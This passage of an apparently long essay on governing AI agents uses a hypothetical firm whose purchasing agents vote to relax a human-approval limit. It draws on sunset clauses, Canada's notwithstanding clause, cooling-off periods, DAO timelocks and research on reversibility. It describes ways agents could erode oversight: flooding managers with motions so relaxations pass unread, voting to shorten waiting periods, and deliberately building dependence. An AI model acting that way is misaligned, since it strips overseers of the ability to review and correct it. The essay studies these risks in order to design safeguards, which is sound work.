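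#### How Quebec has used it

Quebec's government rejected the 1982 constitution and attached the override to every provincial law. A new government dropped the practice and let the blanket declaration lapse in 1987. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down Quebec's ban on English in commercial signs in *Ford*. The province responded with a new ban on English in outdoor signs, protected by a declaration. In 1993, as the declaration's five years ran out, the same party was still in power and adopted a milder law that allowed other languages if French was predominant and needed no override. A few months earlier, the United Nations Human Rights Committee had found in a non-binding decision that the ban violated freedom of expression.

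According to Mach, governments then used the clause only a handful of times until 2018. Its use has risen sharply since. Saskatchewan used it for a law that requires parents' consent before schools use a pupil's preferred pronouns, and Ontario used it to stop a strike by education workers.

The most disputed case is Quebec's secularism law of June 2019, usually called Bill 21. It bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, and critics say it falls hardest on Muslim women who wear headscarves. The legislature included the declaration in the original law, before any court had considered it. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, reads this as an implicit admission that the law breached the Charter. The governing party won the 2022 election, and the legislature renewed the declaration in 2024, so it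 is now due to expire in 2029.

Of Quebec's three best-known overrides, two ended at or before their first deadline and the third continued. Three cases are far too few to estimate a renewal rate, but they show that an ordinary majority can end a relaxation when it faces a real decision, and can also keep one that remains popular.

#### The Supreme Court's ruling

On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Bill 21. All seven judges agreed that Quebec had validly used section 33, as Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026) explains. They struck down one provision, which required members of the legislature to work with their faces uncovered, because section 33 doesn't apply to the democratic rights the provision infringed. Three judges would also have struck down the ban on religious symbols because the Charter guarantees its rights equally to men and women,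 but four disagreed.

The judges also considered how often a legislature may renew its use of section 33, but there was no majority for or against a limit. The federal government had argued that repeated use amounts to "indirectly amending the Constitution", since a right that nobody can exercise for decades hardly exists. Ontario and Alberta replied that the provinces would never have accepted the Charter without section 33, and that a court which added limits would itself be amending the constitution indirectly. Three judges accepted that a legislature need only meet the formal requirements. Three others thought that it may not use the clause to extinguish a right permanently, and Justice Sheilah Martin left the point open.

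Both sides of this argument apply to the purchasing firm. If managers could renew the exemption every ninety days without limit, the $10,000 baseline could stay in the rules indefinitely without being applied to the agents. But a limit imposed from outside the firm would override a choice the managers had knowingly made. The firm can avoid the dispute by setting a maximum number of renewals when it first adopts its rules. Once the exemption reached that maximum, the managers would have to either let it end or openly change the baseline.

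Another question was whether a court may declare that a law violates rights even though section 33 keeps it in force. Such a declaration would change nothing legally, but voters would learn from it, before the next renewal, which rights the law violates. Alberta objected that issuing declarations would make courts resemble an interest group competing for voters' attention, according to Castanet's *Ottawa urges Supreme Court to set limits*. Saskatchewan's appeal court had accepted such declarations, while Quebec's had rejected them.

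Torys and Mach both report that four of the seven judges said yes. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, is less sure that this settles the law. In his reading, only Justice Nicholas Kasirer had to decide the question, because the other three would have struck down the ban on different grounds. The Court issued no declaration about Bill 21. It will hear a Saskatchewan appeal on the same question in March 2027, with nine judges, three of whom haven't given their views. Hartery's caution seems right, since two of those three could produce a majority either way.

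Quebec's sign law and Britain's detention power both ended within months of a non-binding finding. Both governments also faced other pressures, and governments ignore many such findings, but these cases are some evidence that an independent verdict can help where routine renewal votes do not. The purchasing firm could ask an auditor to report before each vote on what problems the waived approvals would have caught. The auditor would have no power to end the exemption, but the managers could renew it only after receiving the report.

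### AI laws with postponed duties and temporary waivers

Legislators have begun to relax AI laws in similar ways. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, including a requirement to design them so that people can oversee them. Most of these requirements were due to apply in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Postponing a scheduled safeguard is a relaxation under the Belgian court's reasoning about the Brussels low-emission zone.

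The default favours the safeguard, because the duties will begin on the new dates unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments pass another law. But the European Commission justified the delay partly by pointing out that the technical standards companies would rely on were not finished. If they are still unfinished in late 2027, the case for another delay will be as strong as it was for the first. The end date of a postponement is therefore credible only if somebody uses the extra time to prepare.

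In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations through a programme run by the White House's science and technology office. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

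Ten years is a long time in AI, but a cap on renewals is useful, and the older laws lack one. With two-year terms and a 90% renewal rate, a waiver would last 20 years on average without the cap and about 8 years with it. At a 50% renewal rate, the cap would reduce the average only from 4 years to 3.9. It mainly limits renewals that people approve out of habit, without restricting a body that already decides carefully.

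### Who renews, what they know and what a lapse costs

| Relaxation | Who can renew it | Review before renewal | Effect of a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act powers | Congress | Very limited | Power ends for new investigations |
| Section 702 | Congress | Long public dispute | Collection continues until the court's approval ends |
| US national emergencies | The president | Only a notice required | Sanctions and other measures stop |
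| UK 28-day detention | Home secretary and both chambers | No review required by the clause | Limit returns to 14 days |
| UK Coronavirus Act | House of Commons, every six months | 90-minute debate, thin reports | Temporary powers end within 21 days |
| Canadian override | The legislature, after an election | None required | Law stays, but courts can strike it down |
| EU postponement | EU legislators, by a new law | Ordinary lawmaking | Duties begin, whether or not standards are ready |

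Whether a temporary measure lapses seems to depend most on who decides its renewal. The American emergencies continued when the person who held the power could also renew it. In several of the lapses, by contrast, the people deciding had not adopted the measure themselves or needed votes from opponents. A new government let the British detention limit fall and another dropped Quebec's blanket override, while opposition parties ended the Canadian police powers and blocked the renewal of section 702. Quebec's sign law is an exception, and a few remembered lapses can't establish a general rule.

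Agent populations have no elections to change who votes. Giving the decision to managers helps, but the same five managers may be reluctant to admit they were wrong. The firm could replace at least two of the five between adoption and renewal, or require approval from someone who had no part in the original decision. The drawback is that a new manager will know less about why the agents wanted the higher limit.

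The effect of review quality is harder to judge because most of the reviews were poor, which leaves few good ones for comparison. Section 702 drew the longest public argument, but the vote then depended on an appointment. A thorough review may still improve the terms of a renewal, as it did for some American state agencies, and it gives a reluctant voter something to cite.

A relaxation is easier to end when its lapse causes little disruption, but the reason for that matters. The British detention limit could fall because police weren't using the extra days. Canada's override can lapse without disruption because courts take over gradually. Section 702 could lapse with little disruption only because the surveillance continued. The purchasing firm could most easily avoid disruption on 1 April by letting old exemptions continue, but that would defeat the purpose of the date.

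## Waiting periods before a relaxation takes effect

A waiting period delays the start of a relaxation, unlike an expiry date, which ends it after agents have used it. Suppose the purchasing agents vote on 1 March for a $100,000 limit that takes effect on 15 March. The delay is useful only if something in those fourteen days could change the outcome. Voters may calm down, new information may arrive, a different group may vote, people who dislike the change may leave, or somebody may veto it. Human institutions have rules built on each of these possibilities, but some of those rules do very little when the voters are AI agents.

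### Letting passion cool

In the United States, people have three days to cancel certain purchases, such as those from a door-to-door seller. Legislators expected that someone who had signed a contract to get rid of a pushy salesman would reconsider once he had gone.

Buyers rarely use this right. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a telephone survey of businesses, most of them home improvement contractors. Of the 1,875 firms called, 200 agreed to answer, and 155 of those gave buyers a written notice of the right to cancel. Of those 155, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. A 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found nobody who had used the right, although very few were unhappy with what they had bought.

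Low use doesn't prove the right is worthless. Sovern told Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may be offering better deals because buyers can back out, or the right may be doing no good. His survey can't show which explanation is correct. It also missed the nearly nine in ten firms that wouldn't answer, which may well include the pushiest sellers.

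Sovern suggests that people grow attached to choices they have made. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave people either a mug or a candy bar, and about nine in ten refused to swap. The firm's managers could become attached in the same way. A manager who doesn't object to a motion on 1 March because two weeks remain to do so may consider the new limit settled by 10 March.

The evidence on handguns is more favourable to delay, although researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Some American states make buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before they receive a gun. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) compared how deaths changed between 1970 and 2014 in states that adopted a wait and in other states. They estimate that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. They also found a 17% fall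 in gun homicides when they looked separately at the years around 1994, when a federal law imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not chosen one. The suicide estimate is less certain, because it doesn't hold up when they allow each state its own long-term trend.

The American research institute RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides in *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020). A later RAND study, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), gave a much weaker result for homicides. It estimates that gun homicides were 1% lower five years after a state adopted a waiting period, with a 95% interval from 13% lower to 14% higher, which excludes a fall of 17%. Part of the gap may come from method, since Schell and colleagues assumed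 beforehand that a single law was unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20% in either direction, which pulls estimates towards zero.

The evidence that waiting periods reduce suicide is somewhat better. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 paper by Arnold and Priestley, who found about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall. These results are compatible with Schell and colleagues' range for suicides. The effect is also plausible because many suicide attempts are impulsive and the impulse passes.

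AI agents have no impulse of this kind. How a language model votes depends on the model, its instructions and the text it receives. If the two hundred agents receive the same text on 15 March as on 1 March, they will vote much as they did before, apart from some random variation. A log full of complaints about a stalled production line can influence them much as agitation influences people, but the complaints will have the same effect two weeks later if they are still in the log. The firm could test this influence in minutes by repeating the vote without the complaints. So a wait meant only to let tempers cool has no effect on the agents, though it may help a manager frustrated by a bad week with the approval queue.

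### Letting information arrive

The five-day wait in the federal handgun law of 1994 also gave local police time to check the buyer's background. In November 1998 an instant computerised check replaced the federal wait, and many states then dropped their waiting periods. This was sensible if the wait served only to allow time for the check, but if Luca and colleagues are right, it also prevented homicides, and those states gave up that benefit without meaning to. Before a firm shortens a wait because its software has become faster, it should check whether the wait serves any other purpose.

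A waiting period can also end before the relevant information arrives. In the 1981 consumer survey, about 82% of buyers said their goods had not arrived within the three-day cancellation period, so they had to decide whether to cancel before seeing them.

This reason for waiting still applies when agents vote, but the agents already have the firm's logs and can process them in minutes. Evidence from outside the logs takes longer to get. Software could replay last quarter's purchases under the $100,000 limit in an hour, but testing whether the agents accept forged supplier records might take three days, and asking the firm's insurer whether it would still cover fraud losses might take two weeks. When the agents adopt the motion, the managers should therefore list what they need to know, and the wait should end only when they know it. With a fixed fourteen-day period, the new limit could take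 effect on 15 March even if nobody had tested the agents with forged records.

Even a long waiting period can't show how a relaxation works in practice, because the old limit still applies during the wait. Managers can learn that only from a pilot or from the relaxation's first term before it expires.

### Letting a different electorate decide

Several European constitutions require two parliamentary votes on an amendment, with an election between them. In Sweden, parliament must adopt identical wording both times. The delay gives voters a chance to replace the people who proposed the change. Finland has a similar rule, but its parliament can skip the election if five-sixths of the votes cast declare the amendment urgent and two-thirds then approve it. It used this exception in 2018 to loosen the constitution's protection of secret communications for a new intelligence law.

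Such rules may not restrain change much on their own. Ginsburg and Melton's *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) compares the formal amendment rule with what they call amendment culture, meaning a country's shared attitudes towards changing its constitution. They measure this culture by how often the country amended its previous constitution, and find that it predicts amendments better than the rule does. In their data, countries that require votes in more than one parliamentary session amend their constitutions more often than countries that don't.

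That last result is a correlation and probably doesn't mean that a second vote encourages amendments. The measure of culture is also weaker for countries that kept their old amendment rule in their new constitution, because the earlier rate of amendment partly reflects the rule, and some of the rule's influence will be mistaken for culture. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that a procedure that looks demanding on paper will slow people down.

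The problem is more basic for agents, because a second vote in which the same two hundred agents receive the same information nearly repeats the first. If a blind spot produced 190 votes on 1 March, it will produce about 190 on 15 March. That 95% majority would also be enough to skip the wait under a fast route like Finland's. The closest thing these agents have to an amendment culture is their shared model's tendency to approve certain changes, which stays the same between votes.

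The firm could deliberately change who casts the second vote. It might use agents built on another developer's model, which would catch some errors but not those that both models share. It could also hold the second vote after its next model upgrade. As in an election, new voters would replace the old ones, but the firm and the developer would choose them, and a newer model from the same developer may have the same blind spot. Giving the second vote to the managers is simpler and changes who votes far more.

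A delay could even make the first vote easier to win, since some experiments suggest that agents approve deferred measures more readily.

### Letting people leave

Banks in the European Union must normally give customers two months' notice before changing the terms of a payment account. Customers cannot vote on or veto the change, but they can avoid it by closing the account free of charge before it takes effect.

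This function depends on whether the people at risk can leave, not on who votes, so it works as well for a rule made by agents as for one made by a bank's directors. In the purchasing firm, most of them can't leave. The owners bear the cost of a forged supplier record, and they can't withdraw from their own purchasing department for a quarter. If the agents instead bought supplies for forty client companies, each with money on deposit, the clients could leave. A client that had chosen the service because a human approved every order above $10,000 should have time to withdraw its deposit before that changes.

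The waiting period then has to be longer than the time a client needs to leave. If a client needs six weeks to find another purchasing service, fourteen days' notice warns it of the change without giving it time to switch. The clients who care most about oversight will also probably leave first, and those who remain are less likely to object to the next relaxation.

### Letting someone veto

Most laws passed by the elected council of Washington, D.C. must wait while the US Congress reviews them, usually for thirty days, or sixty for criminal laws. The count excludes weekends and long recesses. A law takes effect at the end of the review unless both chambers pass a resolution against it and the president signs that resolution. This is close to what the purchasing firm needs, because a body with authority over the rule-maker can stop a rule before it applies. In the first fifty years of the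 arrangement, Congress blocked only four laws.

As with the shoppers, the low number has two possible explanations. The council may avoid passing laws that Congress would block, or members of Congress may pay little attention to most of the council's laws. In both systems the contract or law stands if nobody acts, so an observer can't tell approval from inattention.

Telling people about a right in person may make them more likely to use it in time. Sovern found that 53% of sellers who gave only a written notice said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right in person. Cancellation remained uncommon in both groups, and sellers who mention the right may differ in other ways, such as having customers who ask more questions. But it takes little effort to have someone tell the managers in a meeting that a motion will take effect on 15 March,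 instead of relying on a line in a weekly email.

A veto is the most important reason to delay a relaxation, because it doesn't require the agents to change their minds.

### Timelocks

DAOs offer the nearest working model, since many use timelocks on software that holds other people's money. Once a vote passes, the software puts the exact instructions in a public queue, with the earliest time they can run. After that time, anyone can trigger them. In some DAOs, a guardian can cancel the instructions while they are queued.

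Compound, a lending service whose timelock many other projects have copied, uses a delay of two days. An approved change lapses if nobody triggers it within fourteen days after the delay ends. Members can vote to alter the delay, but that change must also go through the timelock, and the code doesn't accept a delay shorter than two days. The purchasing firm should copy this rule. Otherwise, the agents could vote to cut the wait from fourteen days to one minute and then vote for the $100,000 limit.

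Delays in these organisations commonly range from one day to about two weeks. One purpose is to give users an exit window, which is time to withdraw their money before a change they dislike takes effect. L2BEAT, which rates blockchain networks and also votes in Arbitrum's DAO, requires an exit window of at least thirty days for its highest rating. Lido, a service that pools deposits of the cryptocurrency ether, lets depositors delay a change by locking up their tokens in protest. Once they have locked 1% of the total, the wait gets longer, and at 10% the change can't go ahead until those who want to leave have withdrawn.

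The firm could borrow this idea by letting any one manager extend the wait by a week. A manager with a suspicion would then have time to investigate without first persuading two colleagues.

Timelocks have also failed. In April 2022, an attacker took over a vote at Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. In an emergency, Beanstalk let a two-thirds majority pass a proposal after one day, without the usual voting period. The attacker borrowed enough voting power for a few seconds to reach that majority, approved a proposal that emptied the project's reserves, and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The proposal had been public for roughly a day, but nobody stopped it.

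In May 2023, the members of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, approved a malicious proposal. The proposer described it as using the same logic as a proposal the members had passed earlier. However, the code contained an addition that let the proposer replace it after the vote, and the proposer then took control of the organisation. The ordinary waiting period ran in full, but too few people compared the code with the description. Managers who read only the agents' summary of a motion could make the same mistake, so they need to see the exact change to the rules.

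Compound, by contrast, was harmed by its delay in September 2021. An approved update mistakenly paid users tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens they had not earned. The developers noticed the error quickly, but the fix had to go through the same process of about a week, and the wrong payments continued in the meantime. This is a good argument for delaying only relaxations, so that managers can restore an old limit at once.

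Emergency routes create a similar conflict, because a route fast enough to fix an error may also be fast enough to pass a harmful change. The firm can largely avoid this conflict by allowing only emergency changes that increase oversight. If a production line stops because an order is waiting for approval, a manager can approve that order at once without changing the rule.

### Sizing the delay to reading time

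Two days may be enough for a careful person to read one proposal, depending on how many others are waiting. Suppose the agents adopt twelve motions a day that the software can't clear as harmless, and a manager needs three hours per motion to compare all five dimensions of oversight, check the replay of past orders and read the exact wording. That makes 36 hours of work a day. Five managers who each spend six hours a day on motions have only 30 hours between them. Even that is a generous estimate, because in the earlier example they spent the same 30 hours approving orders.

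The queue therefore grows by six hours every working day. If the managers read the motions in order, a motion filed on day 50 waits ten days behind 300 hours of reading, and one filed on day 150 waits thirty days behind 900 hours. With a waiting period of thirty working days, every motion filed after about day 150 takes effect before anyone has read it.

The arrangement looks sound for the first seven months because the managers read every motion before its deadline. But they would notice that they are reading each motion a little later in its waiting period than the last.

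After day 150, if the managers continue strictly in order, they will read all later motions too late. If they skip motions that have already taken effect, they can read ten of each day's twelve in time, and the other two will take effect unread. They would do better to read the riskiest motions first, but someone would have to judge each motion's risk before anyone had read it.

A longer wait only postpones the point at which motions begin to pass unread. If the wait is sixty days instead of thirty, this happens after day 300. The number of motions matters much more, as the table shows for a thirty-day wait.

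| Motions a day | Reading needed | Queue grows each day by | Motions pass unread after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 hours | 0 | Never |
| 10 | 30 hours | 0, with no slack | Never, if nobody is ever ill |
| 12 | 36 hours | 6 hours | Day 150 |
| 15 | 45 hours | 15 hours | Day 60 |
| 24 | 72 hours | 42 hours | Day 21 |

Agents can double the number of motions overnight at almost no cost, while the firm would need months to hire and train five more managers. Even if no agent intends to overwhelm anyone, two hundred agents that each suggest one improvement about every three weeks would produce more than twelve motions a working day.

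The waiting period also has to be counted in working hours. Event Horizon's planned 22-hour veto window could open at six on a Friday evening and close at four on Saturday afternoon. A firm whose managers work on weekdays should exclude weekends and holidays from the count, much as Congress does when it reviews the laws of Washington, D.C.

The firm could accept no more than eight motions a day. These take 24 hours to read in total, which four managers can do between them if the fifth is away. The agents would have to decide which of their ideas matter most, which is useful in itself. But this cap wouldn't limit the length of each motion, so agents that want twelve changes could combine them into four motions that take nine hours each to read. Capping the reading time would be better, for instance by sending back any motion that a manager can't finish in three hours.

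A cap on the number of motions gives the managers time to read them all, so their silence is better evidence that they don't object. But a motion still takes effect if they do nothing. If three of the five managers are ill for a month, the other two can read only four motions a day, and the rest will start to take effect unread once the waiting period ends.

Under a rule of **no effect without human sign-off**, a relaxation starts only after a manager has read it and the managers have approved it. Until then, the $10,000 limit stays in force, however long the queue grows. At twelve motions a day, about 500 would be waiting after a working year of 250 days, and a new one would take fifty days to reach a manager. Some good ideas would be out of date by then, but no safeguard would lapse because managers hadn't read a motion in time.

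A long queue puts pressure on the people who sign off to review each motion faster. The managers could clear twelve motions a day with only a small cut in review time, from three hours each to two and a half. At 24 a day they would have 75 minutes for each motion, and at 120 they would have 15. Every relaxation would still have a human signature, but the signature would give little assurance that anyone had reviewed the motion properly.

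Sign-off is the better default because oversight stays in place when it fails, but it needs a cap so that reviewers actually read what they sign. The limit of four or five relaxations in force at once, suggested earlier to keep renewals manageable, would help here too. Agents would have little reason to file twelve motions a day if only one more relaxation could take effect.

Once human approval is compulsory, the waiting period can be a minimum delay, perhaps five working days, rather than a deadline for objections. Even a manager who has read the motion can't put it into effect sooner. The delay leaves time for the test with forged records to finish, for another manager to disagree, and for clients to hear about the change. It also protects a manager from being rushed by two hundred agents reporting every hour that the production line is waiting.

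## Whether a relaxation can be undone

Managers will sometimes approve a relaxation that turns out to be a mistake, however carefully they read the motion. A reversibility requirement should let them undo it, but undoing the $100,000 limit could mean three things. They could repeal the rule, returning the limit to $10,000. They could restore the practice, so that competent people examine orders above $10,000 as thoroughly as before. Or they could repair the harm the higher limit caused while it was in force.

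### Rule, practice and harm

A firm can succeed at the first of these and fail at the other two. Suppose the firm dismisses three of the five approvers who together handled 120 orders a day, at fifteen minutes each, once the higher limit takes effect. Two months later, it discovers that the agents have been paying a fake supplier, and the managers repeal the higher limit the same morning.

At the old pace, the two remaining approvers can read 48 orders a day, so 720 orders are waiting after ten working days. To keep production going, they cut their time to six minutes an order. The firm has restored the old rule, but orders won't get the same scrutiny as before until it has hired and trained three people. Even then, the money that went to the forged supplier may be gone.

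Small losses can be as irreversible as large ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Better instructions could have prevented further gifts but wouldn't have recovered the console.

Restoring the practice is the most useful of the three to require. Managers can repeal almost any rule, so requiring only that they be able to do so would exclude almost no relaxations. Requiring the firm to be able to repair all harm would exclude too many, since even under the old limit it can't always recover money from a dishonest supplier. The firm can limit the harm in other ways, for instance with a pilot or a cap on total spending under the exemption.

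### What the option to undo is worth

Economists worked out in the 1970s how to value the ability to undo a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result. If people may learn more later, an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage, because it stops them from using what they learn. Comparing only average returns ignores this disadvantage and favours irreversible choices too often.

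Suppose a relaxation yields 10 in each period if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, and loses 30 in each period if it is unsafe. There are two periods, and one period of use reveals which kind it is. On average, a single period is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

If the firm can't undo the relaxation, two periods are worth 4. If it can undo it for free, the first period is still worth 2, but the firm continues into the second only if the relaxation is safe. The second period is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, for a total of 10. The ability to undo is therefore worth 6, because it removes a 20% chance of losing another 30.

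If undoing the relaxation costs c, the firm pays c with probability 0.2, and the total falls to 10 − 0.2c. Once c exceeds 30, undoing costs more than the loss it would prevent, so the firm would leave even an unsafe relaxation in place, and the total stays at 4.

The firm could also wait one period before deciding. If it learns during that period whether the relaxation is safe without adopting it, perhaps from tests with forged supplier records, it adopts the relaxation in the second period only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 8, so it is better than immediate adoption once c exceeds 10. But if the firm can learn this only by using the relaxation, waiting is worth just 2, which is less than the value of adopting the relaxation irreversibly at the start.

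A pilot avoids this problem. In the table, the pilot gives the higher limit to twenty of the two hundred agents in the first period. The table assumes that the gains, losses and cost of undoing are a tenth as large as under full adoption, and that the pilot provides as much information.

| Cost of undoing | Adopt for all agents | Wait, truth comes out anyway | Wait, only use reveals it | Pilot with 10% of agents |
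|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 7.6 |

When a relaxation is hard to undo, the pilot works almost as well as waiting if information will arrive without it, and far better than waiting if no information will arrive.

The results depend heavily on the probability that the relaxation is unsafe, which nobody at the firm knows. If it is 25% instead of 20%, the average gain from one period is zero, and waiting to learn whether the relaxation is safe is better if undoing it costs anything. If it is 10%, even irreversible adoption is worth 12, compared with 9 for waiting. Managers and agents who disagree only modestly about the risk can therefore both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

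The example also assumes that the firm always discovers an unsafe relaxation in the first period. If the firm would notice the problem only with probability q, the ability to undo the relaxation for free is worth 6q. Suppose the firm would learn of the danger only from an attack, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 36 per quarter. The ability to undo the relaxation is then worth less than 0.2, because the managers would almost never have a reason to use it. A firm that pays to keep its approvers available should therefore also pay to look for problems.

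### Whether people keep the skill

A relaxation may become harder to undo as people fall out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to help spot these growths. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the software. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

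The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so something else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

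*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), was more reassuring. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

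| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once people work without help again.

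That is plausible, but the two studies conflict less than they appear to, because their ranges overlap and they counted different things. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI could have been between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. The Polish estimate was 31% lower, with an interval from 11% to 47% lower.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, is also hopeful, because detection without AI held up over a long period. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may have improved over the study's three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

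These doctors all kept examining patients. An approver who moves to another department stops reading orders and could lose more skill than the doctors did, though checking an invoice may be easier to relearn than spotting a small growth on a moving image. The medical studies are a good reason for the firm to test its own approvers, but not a basis for predicting the result.

### How dependence raises the cost

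A relaxation also becomes harder to undo as other people come to rely on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a whole society could lose control in this way without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, people lose bargaining power. Each replacement may be a sensible response to competition, and a loss in one area can speed up losses in others, for example when firms that no longer need workers lobby for laws that suit them. The result could be an irreversible loss of human influence.

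Something similar would happen in the purchasing firm if production staff got used to same-day orders, sold the warehouse that held spare packaging and promised customers faster delivery. Suppose the cost of undoing the higher limit is 5 in the first quarter and rises by 5 each quarter. By the seventh quarter it is 35, more than the 30 lost each quarter under an unsafe relaxation. Managers who looked only one quarter ahead would keep a limit they knew to be harmful. Agents might create such dependence on purpose, but it can also grow unintentionally.

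Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* reply that AI systems that reliably served people could warn them about these losses and bargain on their behalf. People can also keep some power when their work is no longer needed, as pensioners do through votes and savings. The paper's argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured how fast such losses would build up or whether they would become permanent.

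The reply is fairly convincing for the firm's owners, who would still own the firm even if agents did all the buying. It is less convincing for restoring oversight, because a warning is useful only to someone who can still act on it. Even if an excellent monitoring system showed that the higher limit was dangerous, the managers would still need five approvers to restore the lower one.

### Whether rollback works for agents

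Repealing a rule leaves the agents' earlier actions in place, and undoing those actions is a difficult technical problem. According to *POLAR* (2026), classical planning theorists in computer science call an action reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. By that definition, dismissing the approvers is reversible, since the firm could eventually hire equally good replacements. Because the definition ignores how long this takes, what it costs and who has to do it, *POLAR* treats reversibility as a matter of degree.

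*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent stores from the changes it makes to the outside world. The firm can always delete stored information, because it is only data. It may only be able to compensate for an outside change, which leaves things in an acceptable state but not the original one. For example, it might return unwanted goods and pay a restocking fee.

Even stored information can be hard to remove completely. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that deleting an item often leaves its content in summaries made from it. A purchasing agent might keep a note from February that $60,000 orders need no approval. After the old limit returns, the ordering software would block such an order, but the agent might keep promising suppliers an immediate answer.

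Only 27 of the 435 works the survey classified offered any form of rollback, possibly because most stored information is disposable and nobody needs to roll it back. The survey accepts this reason for temporary data but not for information that lasts and has consequences. A record of what an agent may spend clearly belongs in the second group. The survey also recommends linking every action to the records that justified it. If each order named the exemption it relied on, the firm could list every order to re-examine when an exemption turned out to be a mistake.

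In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A purchase always fails the third condition, because the supplier has received the order. The firm's approval process could meet the first two, unless only the software vendor can switch the approval step back on.

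Restoring an old state can also destroy good work done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed it, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other writer's work. Merging the versions preserved that work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. These were small tests on invented files, but the problem is general.

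Restoring an old copy of the firm's rule book could do the same damage. Suppose the managers save a copy in January, just before the higher limit takes effect, and in February they add a rule that a human must approve every order from a new supplier. If they restore the January copy in April, they remove both the higher limit and the February rule. It would be safer to change back only the limit and then check any later rule that refers to it.

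People also disagree about what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools on a five-level scale. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, he gave 75 the same rating as the draft, rated 67 harder to undo and rated 6 easier. Because Sufi was checking his own paper's ratings with AI help, his review can't show which ratings are right. But the disagreements were mostly in one direction. Some concerned who can carry out the recovery and whether outsiders had seen the change, and someone certifying a relaxation as reversible could easily overlook these points.

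### Permissions that depend on reversibility

Reversibility can also help decide how much freedom agents get initially. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests standing permissions for routine tasks that have low stakes and are easy to undo. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, an agent would get access only for the task at hand, sometimes with human approval. Under the proposal, the software can pass a failed task to another agent if the task is reversible, but it must stop or call a person if the task is irreversible and critical. The paper's examples of irreversible tasks include making a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider.

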